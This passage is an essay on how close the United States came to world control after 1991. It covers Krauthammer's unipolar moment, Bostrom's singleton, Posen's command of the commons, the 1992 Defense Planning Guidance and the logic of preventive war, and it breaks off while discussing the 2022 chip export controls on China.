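# The unipolar moment: how close the United States came to world control after 1991, and why its lead eroded

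## Unipolarity, hegemony and the singleton: the terms and the events since 1989

The unipolar moment is the period after the Cold War in which the United States was the world's only great power. It began in 1989, when the Soviet Union let its client states in Eastern Europe go their own way, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Two superpowers had divided much of the world between them for four decades. Afterwards the United States had the largest economy, the strongest air and naval forces, and alliances with most of the other rich states. The phrase comes from *The Unipolar Moment* (1990), an essay by the American columnist Charles Krauthammer that appeared about a year before the Soviet collapse.

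Scholars of international relations have separate words for the size of the American lead and for how much control over other countries came with it, but they and everyone else use these words rather loosely.

### Being strongest and being obeyed

A *pole* is a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states can use to get their way, and that also scores high in every category: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces, and the competence of its institutions. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, take this definition from the theorist Kenneth Waltz and count four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one from the 1990s. A pole does not always get its way. In the late 1940s the American economy was larger, relative to the others, than at any time since, because the war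 had wrecked its competitors. Yet the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass, as the political scientist Nuno Monteiro points out in *Unrest Assured* (2011), and Moscow decided what happened in Eastern Europe.

*Unipolarity* is a distribution of power with only one pole. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States accounted for 46 percent of the world's military spending in 2006, and Britain, the next-highest of the major powers, for 5 percent. They insist that the word covers only material resources and leaves open whether other states follow the strongest one. Cuba, a small, poor island ninety miles from Florida, did not follow the United States despite decades of sanctions. By 1999, as the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington noted in *The Lonely Superpower*, Fidel Castro had survived eight American presidents.

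Huntington used a stricter definition, under which a world is unipolar only if the superpower can settle important international issues alone and no combination of other states can stop it. Rome was roughly in that position in its own world for several centuries. He called the world of 1999 "uni-multipolar" because the United States needed some group of other major states to settle a key issue, though it could usually block what the others wanted. This describes the late 1990s well, but his definition of unipolarity makes control part of the term's meaning, so one can no longer ask how much control a unipole has.

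The meaning of "pole" is also disputed. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that the great powers of the past were never equal in size. Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan counted as poles because they could influence the calculations of other leading states and make a good showing against them in war. This standard makes it easier to identify a second pole today than one that requires rough parity with the United States.

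*Hegemony* is a relationship in which other states largely follow one state's lead, by consent or under pressure. Monteiro defines it more strictly, calling a state a hegemon only if it controls the external behaviour of all the others. The Gulf War of 1991 fits the looser definition. After Iraq seized Kuwait, the United States assembled a coalition that included Arab governments, secured Soviet support and drove the Iraqi army out. But the need to keep its allies limited what it could do, and it stopped while the Iraqi army was in flight. Krauthammer (2002), in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, quotes Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser during the war, who later explained that if Washington had gone on to occupy Iraq and remove Saddam Hussein, its Arab allies "would have deserted us".

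*Primacy* means the position of the strongest state, and also the policy of keeping that position. *America Revived*, by the former American diplomat Robert Blackwill, describes a "primacy school" in Washington which holds that the United States must remain unrivalled in every region and must prevent the return of a *peer competitor*, a state able to contest every kind of American power. Being the strongest state did not let Washington write the rules that others adopted. When governments negotiated a ban on land mines in 1997, the United States refused to sign, chiefly because it wanted to keep the mines that guard the line between the two Koreas. More than 120 governments signed the ban without it.

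*Balancing* is an effort by weaker states to check a stronger one. In "hard" balancing they build up arms or join alliances, as the coalitions against Napoleon did. In "soft" balancing, as Pape (2005) describes it in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, they use international institutions, economic statecraft and diplomatic arrangements to delay or frustrate the strong state's policies. T.V. Paul, in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), treats the resistance to the Iraq war in 2002 and 2003 as an attempt at soft balancing. The United States could not get France or Russia to approve the war, and it invaded without the votes it wanted in the United Nations Security Council.

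### Bostrom's singleton

None of these words describes a world under one authority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, proposed one that does. In mathematics a singleton is a set with a single member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note that a philosophy journal published in 2006, uses the term for any world order with only one "decision-making agency at the highest level". Bostrom names two powers that such an agency would have:

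1. it could stop anything that threatened its survival or its supremacy, whether the threat arose inside its domain or outside;
2. it could effectively control the main features of that domain, among them taxes and the allocation of territory (who holds which land).

The first condition requires more than an absence of rivals. A state may have no rival today and still be unable to stop one from emerging over the next thirty years. The second condition is even further from anything in recent history. To pay for its deployment in the Gulf in 1990, the United States had to send its secretaries of state and the treasury around the world to ask other governments for money, because it had no power to tax them.

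World government is only one of many types of singleton in Bostrom's sense. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, but so could a moral code with no government behind it. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it, and if they can detect and punish breaches, joining becomes the selfish choice for everyone else. If the code were also detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, it would count as the single agency in his broad sense. A singleton could also contain many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does.

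In his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which separate agents, each acting sensibly for itself, produce a result that is bad for all of them. His first example is the arms race. Each state pays for arms because the others do, and none can safely stop alone. A single top-level agency could end the race, but a world of many independent powers may be unable to.

Unipolarity and a singleton can therefore each exist without the other. The world had a single pole in the 1990s, but there was no singleton. Equal states bound by a self-enforcing code would form a singleton even though none of them was dominant.

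Bostrom does not claim that a singleton would be good. If one state turns bad, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers, but a bad singleton would face none of these checks. He still thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states to international bodies. That trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because the breakup of empires since 1945 has helped to raise the membership of the United Nations from 51 to 193, and the world has never gone from several top-level powers to one. He also describes a more direct route, in which an agency with a decisive technological lead uses it to keep others from catching up, above all in the technologies that its security depends on. The American position after 1991 is the nearest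 modern test of that idea, though the lead was smaller than the kind he had in mind.

### Krauthammer's two essays

Krauthammer first gave his argument as a lecture in Washington on 18 September 1990, less than seven weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. He disputed the common expectation that the end of the contest between two superpowers would produce a multipolar world, with centres in Japan, Germany or a united Europe, China and a diminished Soviet Union. Japan's economy in particular impressed people, and the American senator Paul Tsongas said, "The Cold War is over; Japan won."

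Krauthammer answered that economic strength is necessary but not sufficient for great-power status. He cited that summer's crisis, in which Germany and Japan kept a low profile once the shooting started in Kuwait and the European governments each responded in their own way. Only the United States, he argued, had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means "to be a decisive player in any conflict" it chose to enter. He was describing influence well short of rule. By his own account, Washington assembled the Gulf coalition by "leading and prodding, bribing and blackmailing", and the coalition's multilateral form was mostly meant to satisfy opinion at home.

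He also predicted a revival of isolationism on the left and the right, although many people thought Americans would now unite behind an active foreign policy. They thought war had become less likely too, but he expected more of it, from what he called "Weapon States". These were small, aggressive countries such as Iraq, armed with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and with missiles to deliver them. Somebody would have to deny them the technology and, if that failed, disarm them, and he saw no candidate except the United States. He wrote that the alternative to unipolarity was chaos.

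He never thought the position permanent, and expected great powers equal to the United States to appear "in perhaps another generation or so". If the Americans ruined their economy, the moment might last one decade; otherwise he gave it three or four, ending between 2020 and 2030. He thought the danger was domestic, and blamed low savings, poor schools, stagnant productivity and an unwillingness to pay taxes. He denied that military commitments were ruining the country. Defence took 5.4 percent of national product in 1990, compared with almost twice that share under President Kennedy.

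Krauthammer published a sequel in the winter of 2002–03, after the American victory over the Taliban and shortly before the invasion of Iraq. He now thought his 1990 forecast of thirty or forty years, which had seemed bold at the time, was "rather modest", and he argued that the moment had become an era. American military spending exceeded that of the next twenty countries combined. Japan had declined, Germany had stagnated, and China, the one power that had grown, would need decades to mount a challenge. The other great powers had lined up with the United States instead of uniting against it, even more so after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also said outright that he had been wrong about isolationism.

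The new essay also argued for unilateralism, by which Krauthammer meant acting with others where possible but never letting them decide. He repeated his warning about small states with weapons of mass destruction and called for action against Iraq. The war began a few months later, and American inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons there. Krauthammer admitted that ten years of unipolarity were too few to project from, but wrote that the challenge to it came from inside the United States, not from outside. He now gave almost no weight to causes abroad. He kept to this view when the mood changed, and Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Unipolar Moment* (2010), quotes him accusing President Obama of a retreat "by design". His view that American power declines only when Americans choose it largely ignores the possibility that other countries will grow.

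Others thought the period would be shorter. Huntington argued in 1999 that the unipolar moment had already passed, and he expected one or two "uni-multipolar" decades before a truly multipolar century. The main scholarly dispute about unipolarity became how long it would last.

### Main events, 1989–2026

Monteiro dates the end of the Cold War to 1989. By his count, the United States was at war for thirteen of the next twenty-two years.

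- 1989: The Soviet Union allowed its client states in Eastern Europe to determine their own future.
- August 1990: Iraq invaded Kuwait.
- January–February 1991: A coalition under American leadership expelled Iraq from Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power.
- December 1991: The Soviet Union dissolved.
- March 1992: The *New York Times* reported on a leaked Pentagon planning document that aimed to keep new rivals from emerging. The Pentagon later dropped the text.
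- May 1998: India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.
- March 1999: NATO, the American-led alliance, admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. In the same month it began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo.
- September–October 2001: Al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington, and the United States went to war in Afghanistan.
- December 2001: China joined the World Trade Organization.
- March 2003: The United States invaded Iraq without the approval of the Security Council.
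- October 2006: North Korea carried out its first nuclear test.
- August 2008: Russia fought a short war with Georgia.
- September 2008: The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the financial crisis that had begun in American mortgages spread around the world.
- December 2011: The last American troops of the occupation left Iraq. American forces returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State.
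- March 2014: Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine.
- August 2021: The Taliban retook Kabul as American forces withdrew.
- February 2022: Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.
- October 2022: The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 2023: The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that the world was still unipolar, with a smaller American lead than before.
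- April 2025: The United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent, and China restricted exports of rare earths.
- February 2026: New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, reached its expiry date.
- 2026: Randall Schweller, another political scientist, described the international system in a new book as one of "unbalanced bipolarity", with the United States and China as its two poles.

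## How close the United States came to controlling the world

The American lead was widest between the Soviet collapse and about 2003. Other estimates support Krauthammer's comparison of the American military budget with those of the next twenty countries. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, put the number at fifteen to twenty for 2003, and the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, counted 25. On military research and development alone, the United States spent three times as much as the next six powers together. Its military spending took 3.5 percent of GDP, compared with between 5 and 14 percent during the Cold War, so the country could have spent a good deal more.

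The United States' economy was twice the size of Japan's, the next largest at market exchange rates, and in the late 1990s its total research spending nearly equalled that of the next seven richest countries combined. No earlier leading state had been ahead in everything at once. Britain was the leading commercial and naval power after the Napoleonic Wars, but France and Russia each had larger armies and military budgets. In the early 1870s Britain produced 24 percent of the output of the six leading powers, the same share as the United States.

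The United States also already had forces abroad. Their number fell from 480,000 in 1988 to 210,000 in 1997, but most of the bases remained, spread across about three dozen countries and territories. After 1991 the Pentagon added air bases and ports around the Persian Gulf, and after September 2001 it gained access to former Soviet airfields in Central Asia. The richest of the other powers, Japan, Germany, Britain and France, were all American allies.

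### Command of the commons

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, asked what all this equipment allowed the United States to do. His answer, as Posen (2003), in *Command of the Commons*, puts it, was command of the sea, space and the air. The sea and space are "commons" because they belong to no state and give access to much of the globe. Airspace legally belongs to the country below it, but few countries could keep American warplanes out of theirs above 15,000 feet. Command has a precise meaning here:

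- the United States gets vastly more military use out of these areas than anyone else;
- it can credibly threaten to keep others out of them;
- a state that fought it for them would lose, and could not try again for a very long time.

Other countries still send their ships and satellites where they like in peacetime. At the time of Posen's article, the US Navy had twelve aircraft carriers and 54 nuclear-powered attack submarines, while Russia had perhaps 20 to 30 such submarines in service. Nearly half of all active satellites were American. Specialised aircraft could jam an enemy's radars and attack its missile batteries, which made the sky above 15,000 feet fairly safe for American bombers.

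Britain commanded the sea in the nineteenth century, but it could strike quickly only within range of its ships' guns. It could land an army almost anywhere, but the army then had to march slowly inland. The United States could find a target deep inside a continent by satellite and quickly hit it from the air.

American command ended close to the enemy. Posen called the areas where it failed "contested zones": the air below 15,000 feet, the waters within several hundred kilometres of a hostile shore, and the land. The local side in these zones usually cares more about the outcome than the Americans do. It has plenty of young men, knows the ground, may have studied American tactics, and needs only cheap weapons. In the late 1980s an Iranian floating mine of First World War design, worth about $1,500, nearly sank an American frigate. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali gunmen with rifles and rocket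 launchers killed eighteen elite American soldiers. The Somalis lost perhaps thirty times as many, but the Americans withdrew from the country.

Posen expected the United States to go on winning wars in such places, though with losses. He thought its forces were strong enough to protect allies and deter invasions, but not to support a policy of acting alone against every threat. They fell much further short of what controlling the world would require. Posen cites a rule of thumb that keeping order takes between two and twenty soldiers or police officers for every thousand inhabitants. At the low rate, about the level of ordinary American policing, a world of six billion people would need twelve million. The United States had 1.4 million people on active duty. A world ruler would use local police, as empires have done, but would then depend on their obedience.

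*Contested Commons*, a report from CNAS, another Washington think tank, later described American dominance in these areas as increasingly challenged, partly because new powers were rising.

### What the measure does to the result

The size of the United States' lead depends heavily on the measure used. According to a codebook from the Korbel School at the University of Denver, the two most popular measures in statistical research are GDP and the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC).

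CINC dates from 1963 and comes from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on conflicts. According to Wikipedia's *Composite Index of National Capability*, it is the average of a state's percentage shares of six world totals: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. All six count equally, so the huge American lead in military spending affects only a sixth of the score. The index does not include software or precision weapons. China had about a fifth of the world's people and the United States less than a twentieth. The 2007 scores put China first with about 20 percent of world capability and the United States second with about 14 percent, though hardly anyone then thought China was the stronger country.

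GDP avoids the bias towards steel and headcount, but there are two ways to compare it across countries. One converts each country's output at market exchange rates, and the other, purchasing power parity, adjusts for a dollar buying more in a poor country. By Posen's figures, the United States produced 23 percent of world output around 2000 at purchasing power parity, China 10 percent and Japan 7 percent. At exchange rates, the 1999 shares were 29.5 percent for the United States, 3.4 percent for China and 14 percent for Japan. The second-largest economy was therefore China by one method and Japan by the other. Exchange rates are the better guide to what a state can buy abroad, and purchasing power parity is the better guide to how many soldiers it can pay at home.

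The American political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that all such totals count a country's assets and ignore its liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but it also uses up much of that output on needs such as food, policing and pensions before the state can spend anything on power. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42 even though China's economy was much larger. Beckley therefore multiplies GDP by GDP per person, which stands in for how efficiently a country uses its resources. If Y is GDP and P is population, the index is Y²/P.

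For the United States and China around 2000 the calculation runs as follows:

1. With the purchasing-power adjustment, American output was 2.3 times China's (23 against 10 percent of the world total).
2. China had about 4.5 times as many people, so American output per person was about 10 times China's.
3. The product of the two ratios is about 24, which is the American lead on Beckley's index.

At exchange rates the first ratio is 8.7, the second about 39, and the lead comes to roughly 340 to 1.

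A rival might soon close a lead of 2.3 to 1, but not one of 24 to 1. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of Beckley's book, notes that Beckley, Brooks and Wohlforth all think GDP understates American power and overstates China's.

Because Beckley's index has population in the denominator, a country's score falls whenever it gains a person who produces less than half the national average. Poor people therefore lower a country's measured power even when they could serve in its army. Such people matter in Posen's contested zones. He counted 13 million men aged 18 to 32 in Iran and North Korea together, and regarded them as an important military resource. Beckley's index is probably the better guide to which countries can build a fleet of carriers, but it is a poor guide to which countries can be occupied. Controlling the world would require occupying many countries, or at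 least a believable threat to do so.

### Preventing threats

Bostrom's first test is whether an agency can stop any threat to its existence or its supremacy. The United States did well against other states, and no rival alliance formed. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that most major powers had been cutting their military spending relative to GDP since 1995, and in most cases in absolute terms too. China and Russia announced a "strategic partnership", but it never committed either to anything that risked confrontation with Washington. Russia sold China weapons, mostly of Soviet design, because its arms factories needed customers.

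But Russia could still have destroyed the United States with nuclear missiles in an afternoon, despite American superiority in conventional forces. That alone means the United States fails the test as Bostrom words it.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are weaker evidence against American dominance than they seem. Nineteen men hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in a country that spent more on defence than all its plausible enemies combined. The attacks showed that the government could not protect its territory from a small group, but they did not threaten the country's survival or its position among states. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that the American response, a war on the other side of the world and nearly $50 billion of extra defence spending, only confirmed that position.

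Posen thought that no country could challenge the United States in the short term, and that careful spending would keep it ahead in the medium term. But he wrote that a challenge would be difficult to prevent if another country eventually matched it in wealth and technology. Brooks and Wohlforth were not very worried about this, citing estimates by China's intelligence agency that in 2020 China would have between slightly more than a third and slightly more than half of American capabilities.

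### Allocating territory

In August 1990 Iraq tried to end Kuwait's existence as a state by declaring the occupied country an Iraqi province, and the United States reversed this. The Security Council authorised force, the coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991, and a ground offensive in late February took about a hundred hours. The coalition lost 38 aircraft. The bombing did less damage than people thought at the time. Posen cites research showing that it knocked out perhaps 40 percent of Iraq's armoured vehicles and that most of the rest could still move when the ground attack began. Tanks and infantry had to defeat the remaining forces.

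The Gulf War showed that the United States could enforce an existing border, at least in open desert and with most of the world on its side. Drawing a new border is harder, and so is fighting another such war without that support. Huntington noted that when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, no Arab government endorsed the strikes, not even Kuwait's, and Saudi Arabia would not let American fighters based there take part.

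Kosovo comes closer to what Bostrom means by allocation. It was a province of Serbia with an ethnic Albanian majority, and in 1999 Serbian forces were driving Albanians out. NATO bombed for eleven weeks without Security Council approval. The Serbian army used decoys and camouflage, switched its radars on only when it needed them, and came through with little damage. Bridges and power stations were impossible to hide, and Posen thinks their destruction, with the threat of more, made the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević give in.

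The settlement that ended the Kosovo war met NATO's war aims but departed in important ways from its original demands. The accompanying Security Council resolution put Kosovo under United Nations administration but reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity, so the province formally remained part of Yugoslavia. Washington was able to end Serbia's control of Kosovo, but it could not secure general agreement on the province's status. Kosovo declared independence in 2008 with American support, but Serbia, Russia and China have never recognised it, and it has no seat in the United Nations.

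These were small countries, and nobody tried to take Chechnya from Russia when the Russian army reconquered it in 1999 and 2000. The conflict between Israel and the Palestinians also went unsettled, though both depended heavily on American goodwill or money.

### Taxation and common problems

The United States taxed no foreign country. The governments it asked for money for the Gulf War, chiefly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Germany and Japan, paid much of the bill, but they could have refused. The United States itself owed unpaid dues to the United Nations, one of the issues on which Huntington found Washington opposed to most of the world. Sanctions gave it some power over foreigners' incomes. It targeted 35 countries with new sanctions between 1993 and 1996, but Huntington observed that sanctions worked only when other states joined in, which they were doing less and less. One could also argue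 that foreigners paid something like a tax by holding dollars, which amounts to lending to the United States at low interest. But they held dollars by choice, and the introduction of the euro in 1999 gave them an alternative.

The United States also often failed to get its way on problems that required global coordination. Three treaties, including the land mine ban, went ahead without Washington. In 1998, 120 governments voted in Rome to create the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide and war crimes. The United States was one of seven that voted against it, and the court's statute took effect in 2002. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of rich countries. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, but it took effect in 2005.

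In each of these cases the United States could not stop other countries from making a rule but could refuse to be bound by it. Kyoto was weakened most, because the United States was then the largest emitter. In the Doha round of trade talks, which began in 2001, the United States by contrast wanted an agreement and could not get one. The talks broke down in Geneva in July 2008, when the United States and India failed to agree on how far poor countries could raise farm tariffs during a surge of imports.

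The record on arms races was better, since the great powers were spending less on their militaries. It is hard to say how much of that was America's doing, because the end of the Cold War would have cut budgets anyway. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 against American wishes. Posen also credits American command of the commons with the peace and order at sea and in space that other countries also rely on for trade, travel and telecommunications. This command is probably the best example of one state solving a common problem alone, and it worked partly because hardly anyone wanted to challenge it.

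| Criterion | Evidence that the United States met it | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing threats to its existence and supremacy | No rival alliance; falling military budgets in most major powers; command of sea, air and space | Russian nuclear missiles; the attacks of 11 September 2001; no sure way to stop a rival from growing |
| Allocating territory | Kuwait restored in 1991; Serbia forced out of Kosovo in 1999 | Kosovo's status still in dispute; no attempt in Chechnya; no Israeli–Palestinian settlement |
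| Taxation | Allied payments for the Gulf War, by negotiation | No power to tax any other country |
| Solving global coordination problems | Open sea lanes; no arms race among the great powers | Land mine ban, criminal court and Kyoto Protocol without Washington; failure of the Doha round; nuclear tests in South Asia |

### Huntington's reading and the reply

Huntington's "uni-multipolar" label fits most of the right-hand column. He thought that serious military interventions had to meet three conditions: approval from an international organisation such as the United Nations, where Russia, China and France each had a veto; the participation of allied troops; and no American deaths and almost no civilian ones. NATO began bombing Serbia in the month his article appeared. It got around the first condition by acting on its own approval, without a Security Council vote. No American died in combat,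 and the need to meet the third condition helps to explain why the bombers stayed high and NATO did not invade by land.

He also doubted that Americans wanted this role. In a 1997 poll, 13 percent wanted the United States to have a preeminent role in the world, and 74 percent wanted it to share power. He claimed that the United States could veto action by combinations of other states, but the treaties at least partly contradict this.

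Brooks and Wohlforth replied that he had changed the standard for unipolarity. In 1990 the word had meant the absence of a second pole. By the end of the decade people were using it to mean that Washington could fix any problem by itself, a standard nobody had applied to earlier great powers. "If today's American primacy does not constitute unipolarity, then nothing ever will," they wrote. They agreed, however, that the United States could not solve some problems alone, among them disease, migration and global economic instability, and that influence was ultimately worth more than power.

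The two sides differed less about the facts of 2002 than about what to call the arrangement and what would come next. Huntington thought it would soon pass, while Brooks and Wohlforth expected no challenge on the Soviet scale for decades. The Canadian scholar Kim Richard Nossal (1999) had taken a position in between. He accepted Huntington's description of the present but denied that the United States could become an "ordinary" major power any time soon. Brooks and Wohlforth were right that the distribution of power had a single pole, but Huntington's standard is more useful for judging control. Bostrom's is stricter still, since a state could settle every international crisis alone and still be unable to tax people in other countries.

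Of Bostrom's criteria, the United States came nearest to meeting the first, the ability to prevent threats to its own supremacy, and was furthest from having the power to tax. Around 2002 no state could have beaten it at sea or in the air, and none was seriously trying to acquire the means. It still fell short of the first criterion because Russia had nuclear missiles and Washington had no way to preserve the American lead. Brooks and Wohlforth advised Washington to draw China into the world economy, arguing that the American lead was so large that there would be "plenty of time to reverse course if it fails".

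## American plans to prevent a new rival

The Pentagon had worried more about possible rivals than Brooks and Wohlforth later did. Eight weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, its planners wrote a policy for keeping the American lead. Later presidents kept the aim but changed the wording.

### The Defense Planning Guidance of 1992

Every few years the Pentagon writes a classified Defense Planning Guidance, which tells military commanders and civilian officials what to prepare for when they draw up budgets. Zalmay Khalilzad, an official in the Pentagon's policy office, wrote most of the first one after the Cold War. According to the excerpts in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992), the "first objective" in the draft of 18 February 1992 was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival" as dangerous as the Soviet Union had been.

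The drafters reasoned that a country could become a global power only if it controlled enough resources, so the United States had to stop any hostile power from dominating a region that could supply them. They named Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union and Southwest Asia, which includes the Persian Gulf. The richest countries in the first two regions were American allies. Washington was to respect these allies' interests enough that they would not want to challenge its leadership. It was also to deter competitors "from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role", as quoted in Militarist Monitor's *1992 Draft Defense Planning Guidance*.

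Someone leaked the draft, and on 8 March The New York Times published long passages in *Excerpts From Pentagon's Plan* (1992). A day later, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Cool to U.S. Sharing Its Power* (1992) presented the draft as a rejection of calls to share power with other countries. Senior officials also attacked it. In *Senior U.S. Officials Assail Lone-Superpower Policy*, a newspaper report of 11 March, the Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams replied that the department only wanted to prevent "a hostile superpower". According to the American broadcaster PBS, the White House then ordered the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, to rewrite the document.

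The new text of 16 April, later declassified as the Department of Defense's *Defense Planning Guidance* (1992), gave prominence to alliances and called for keeping hostile powers from dominating critical regions. It dropped the language that had offended Germany and Japan but kept the regional reasoning. Krauthammer had liked the original, writing that the alternative was Japanese aircraft carriers in the Strait of Malacca and a nuclear Germany dominating Europe. In *Choosing Primacy* (2018), which draws on declassified records, the historian Hal Brands describes the leaked passages as a blueprint for extending the supremacy the United States had gained from the Soviet collapse.

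### The later strategies

President Clinton's officials avoided this language. *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (Layne, 2006) argues that they still accepted the strategy, and that Clinton and both Presidents Bush tried to prevent new great powers from emerging. In September 2002 George W. Bush published the aim that his father's White House had disowned. His National Security Strategy, the document in which a president sets out foreign and defence policy, called for forces strong enough to dissuade adversaries from building up in the hope of "surpassing, or equaling, the power of the United States".

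By December 2017, the United States had not dissuaded its rivals from challenging it. President Trump's first National Security Strategy, published that month, said that "great power competition returned" and named China and Russia as the challengers. It also concluded that trade and membership of international institutions had mostly failed to turn rivals into partners.

Trump's second administration rejected the goal itself, at least in words. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy*, published that December, accused earlier foreign policy elites of having wanted "permanent American domination of the entire world". It called this a "fundamentally undesirable and impossible goal", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Experts react*. But it also said America should remain the world's "strongest, richest" country, which *Pacific Dialogue*, a commentary in the Chinese state magazine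 *Beijing Review*, treated as proof that little had changed. The strategy commits the United States to preventing other countries from dominating the world and, in some cases, their own regions, which is close to the rewritten guidance of April 1992.

### How the policy was supposed to work

Outspending everyone was meant to discourage rivals before they started:

1. The United States keeps its forces so far ahead that another country would need decades to match them.
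2. A government that thinks of competing sees that it would pay heavily throughout those decades and still be the weaker side.
3. It spends the money on something else, and the American lead survives without a contest.

How well American military spending discourages a rival depends on the size of the rival's economy. If the United States spends 3.5 percent of its output on its military, a country with half its output has to spend 7 percent to match the budget. At 1999 exchange rates, Japan would have needed a little over 7 percent and China about 30 percent, which hardly any government could sustain in peacetime. Matching the budget would only have stopped the gap from widening, because the United States already had ships and aircraft that last for decades. But a country whose economy has grown as large as the American one needs to spend only 3.5 percent. American military spending does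 not stop that growth, so it discourages rivals less as they get richer.

Alliances made Germany and Japan, the countries that could have competed with the United States soonest, less likely to become rivals. Under the 1990 settlement on reunification, Germany stayed in NATO, renounced nuclear weapons and limited its armed forces to 370,000. Japan kept its American bases and spent about 1 percent of its output on defence. American protection gave both countries less reason to arm, and their neighbours less reason to arm against them. Layne says that Washington kept troops permanently in Western Europe, East Asia and the Persian Gulf partly to prevent new poles of power from forming there. NATO later admitted former Soviet allies.

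The United States tried to limit the spread of weapons to stop small states from acquiring a cheap way to hold off American forces. It pressed for the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons, and the treaty's members agreed in 1995. By 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

In exchange for their restraint, allies got security at low cost, access to the American market and a say in alliance decisions. But it is hard to tell how much American policy contributed to the absence of a new rival. Layne observes that Germany, Japan, Russia and China all had internal problems that limited their ability to balance against the United States. Japan's long stagnation probably did more than any Pentagon plan to keep it from becoming a rival.

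None of this gave Washington much leverage over China, which hosted no American troops, had no American security guarantee, and had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. The United States and Europe stopped selling it arms after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but Russia sold it aircraft and submarines. China also did not have to match the American military budget, because missiles and submarines near its coast could make those waters one of Posen's contested zones at a fraction of the cost of a carrier fleet. Meanwhile, the United States supported China's entry to the World Trade Organization and bought its exports, which helped its economy grow.

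### Why there was no preventive war

A leading state can also start a *preventive war*, attacking a rival while it is still weak to stop it from growing stronger. The political scientist James Fearon set out the logic in 1995 as a *commitment problem*. A rising state may sincerely promise to respect the leader's interests, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong. The leader may therefore prefer to fight now, although both would be better off with a peaceful bargain that held.

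A simplified version shows when this happens. Suppose the two states have to settle a dispute over something worth 1 to each. Let p₁ be the leader's chance of winning a war today and p₂ its lower chance after the rival has grown. Let c be the leader's losses from a war and d the rival's, on the same scale.

1. A war today is worth p₁ − c to the leader.
2. If the leader waits, the rival can later expect (1 − p₂) − d from a war, and will refuse any settlement that gives it less.
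3. The most the leader can then get by bargaining is p₂ + d.
4. Fighting now is therefore better for the leader only if p₁ − p₂ > c + d.

The leader gains by attacking when its position will otherwise worsen by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. For example, if its chance of winning will fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, it should attack, because the drop of 0.4 is larger than the combined loss of 0.2.

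Nuclear weapons raise the right-hand side. The shift p₁ − p₂ can never exceed 1, but the loss of several cities would outweigh nearly anything the leader could win, so c alone is larger than 1. In the 1990s China had only about twenty missiles able to reach the American mainland. An attack could have destroyed many of them on the ground, but no president could be sure of destroying them all. American officials had studied attacks on China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, and had dropped the idea even then. The United States fought a preventive war in 2003 against Iraq, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

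Uncertainty about the future also favours waiting. If the rival has only a probability q of ever growing strong, the condition for war becomes q(p₁ − p₂) > c + d. With the same numbers and a 40 percent chance of growth, the left side falls to 0.16 and war is no longer worthwhile. Forecasts in the 1990s were uncertain enough to need this discount. A government that acted on the fear of Japan in 1990 would have attacked an ally that did not become a rival. The Chinese estimates that Brooks and Wohlforth cited in 2002 also gave little cause for alarm.

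The United States also profited from peace with China. American companies manufactured there, consumers bought cheaper goods, and the Chinese government lent Washington money by buying Treasury bonds. A war would have ended these gains, so their loss counts among its costs. The gains also gave powerful people in American business a reason to oppose even mild measures against China.

China's leaders seem to have taken the danger seriously anyway. Layne reads their slogan of a "peaceful rise" as evidence that they feared an American attack before China could turn its wealth into military power. They used the slogan to try to solve the commitment problem, but according to the theory, words would not be enough. China's missiles protected it, as did the money that others made from its growth.

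### From dissuasion to denial

Withholding technology is a much less destructive way to slow a rival than fighting it. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, restricted China's access to advanced computer chips.

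The rule mainly covered chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip above a performance limit, or a computer containing one, and officials would normally refuse it. The rule also covered equipment for making advanced chips, since China could otherwise have produced its own. It applied to some chips made abroad with American technology, which mattered because a Taiwanese company makes the best chips designed by the American firm Nvidia.

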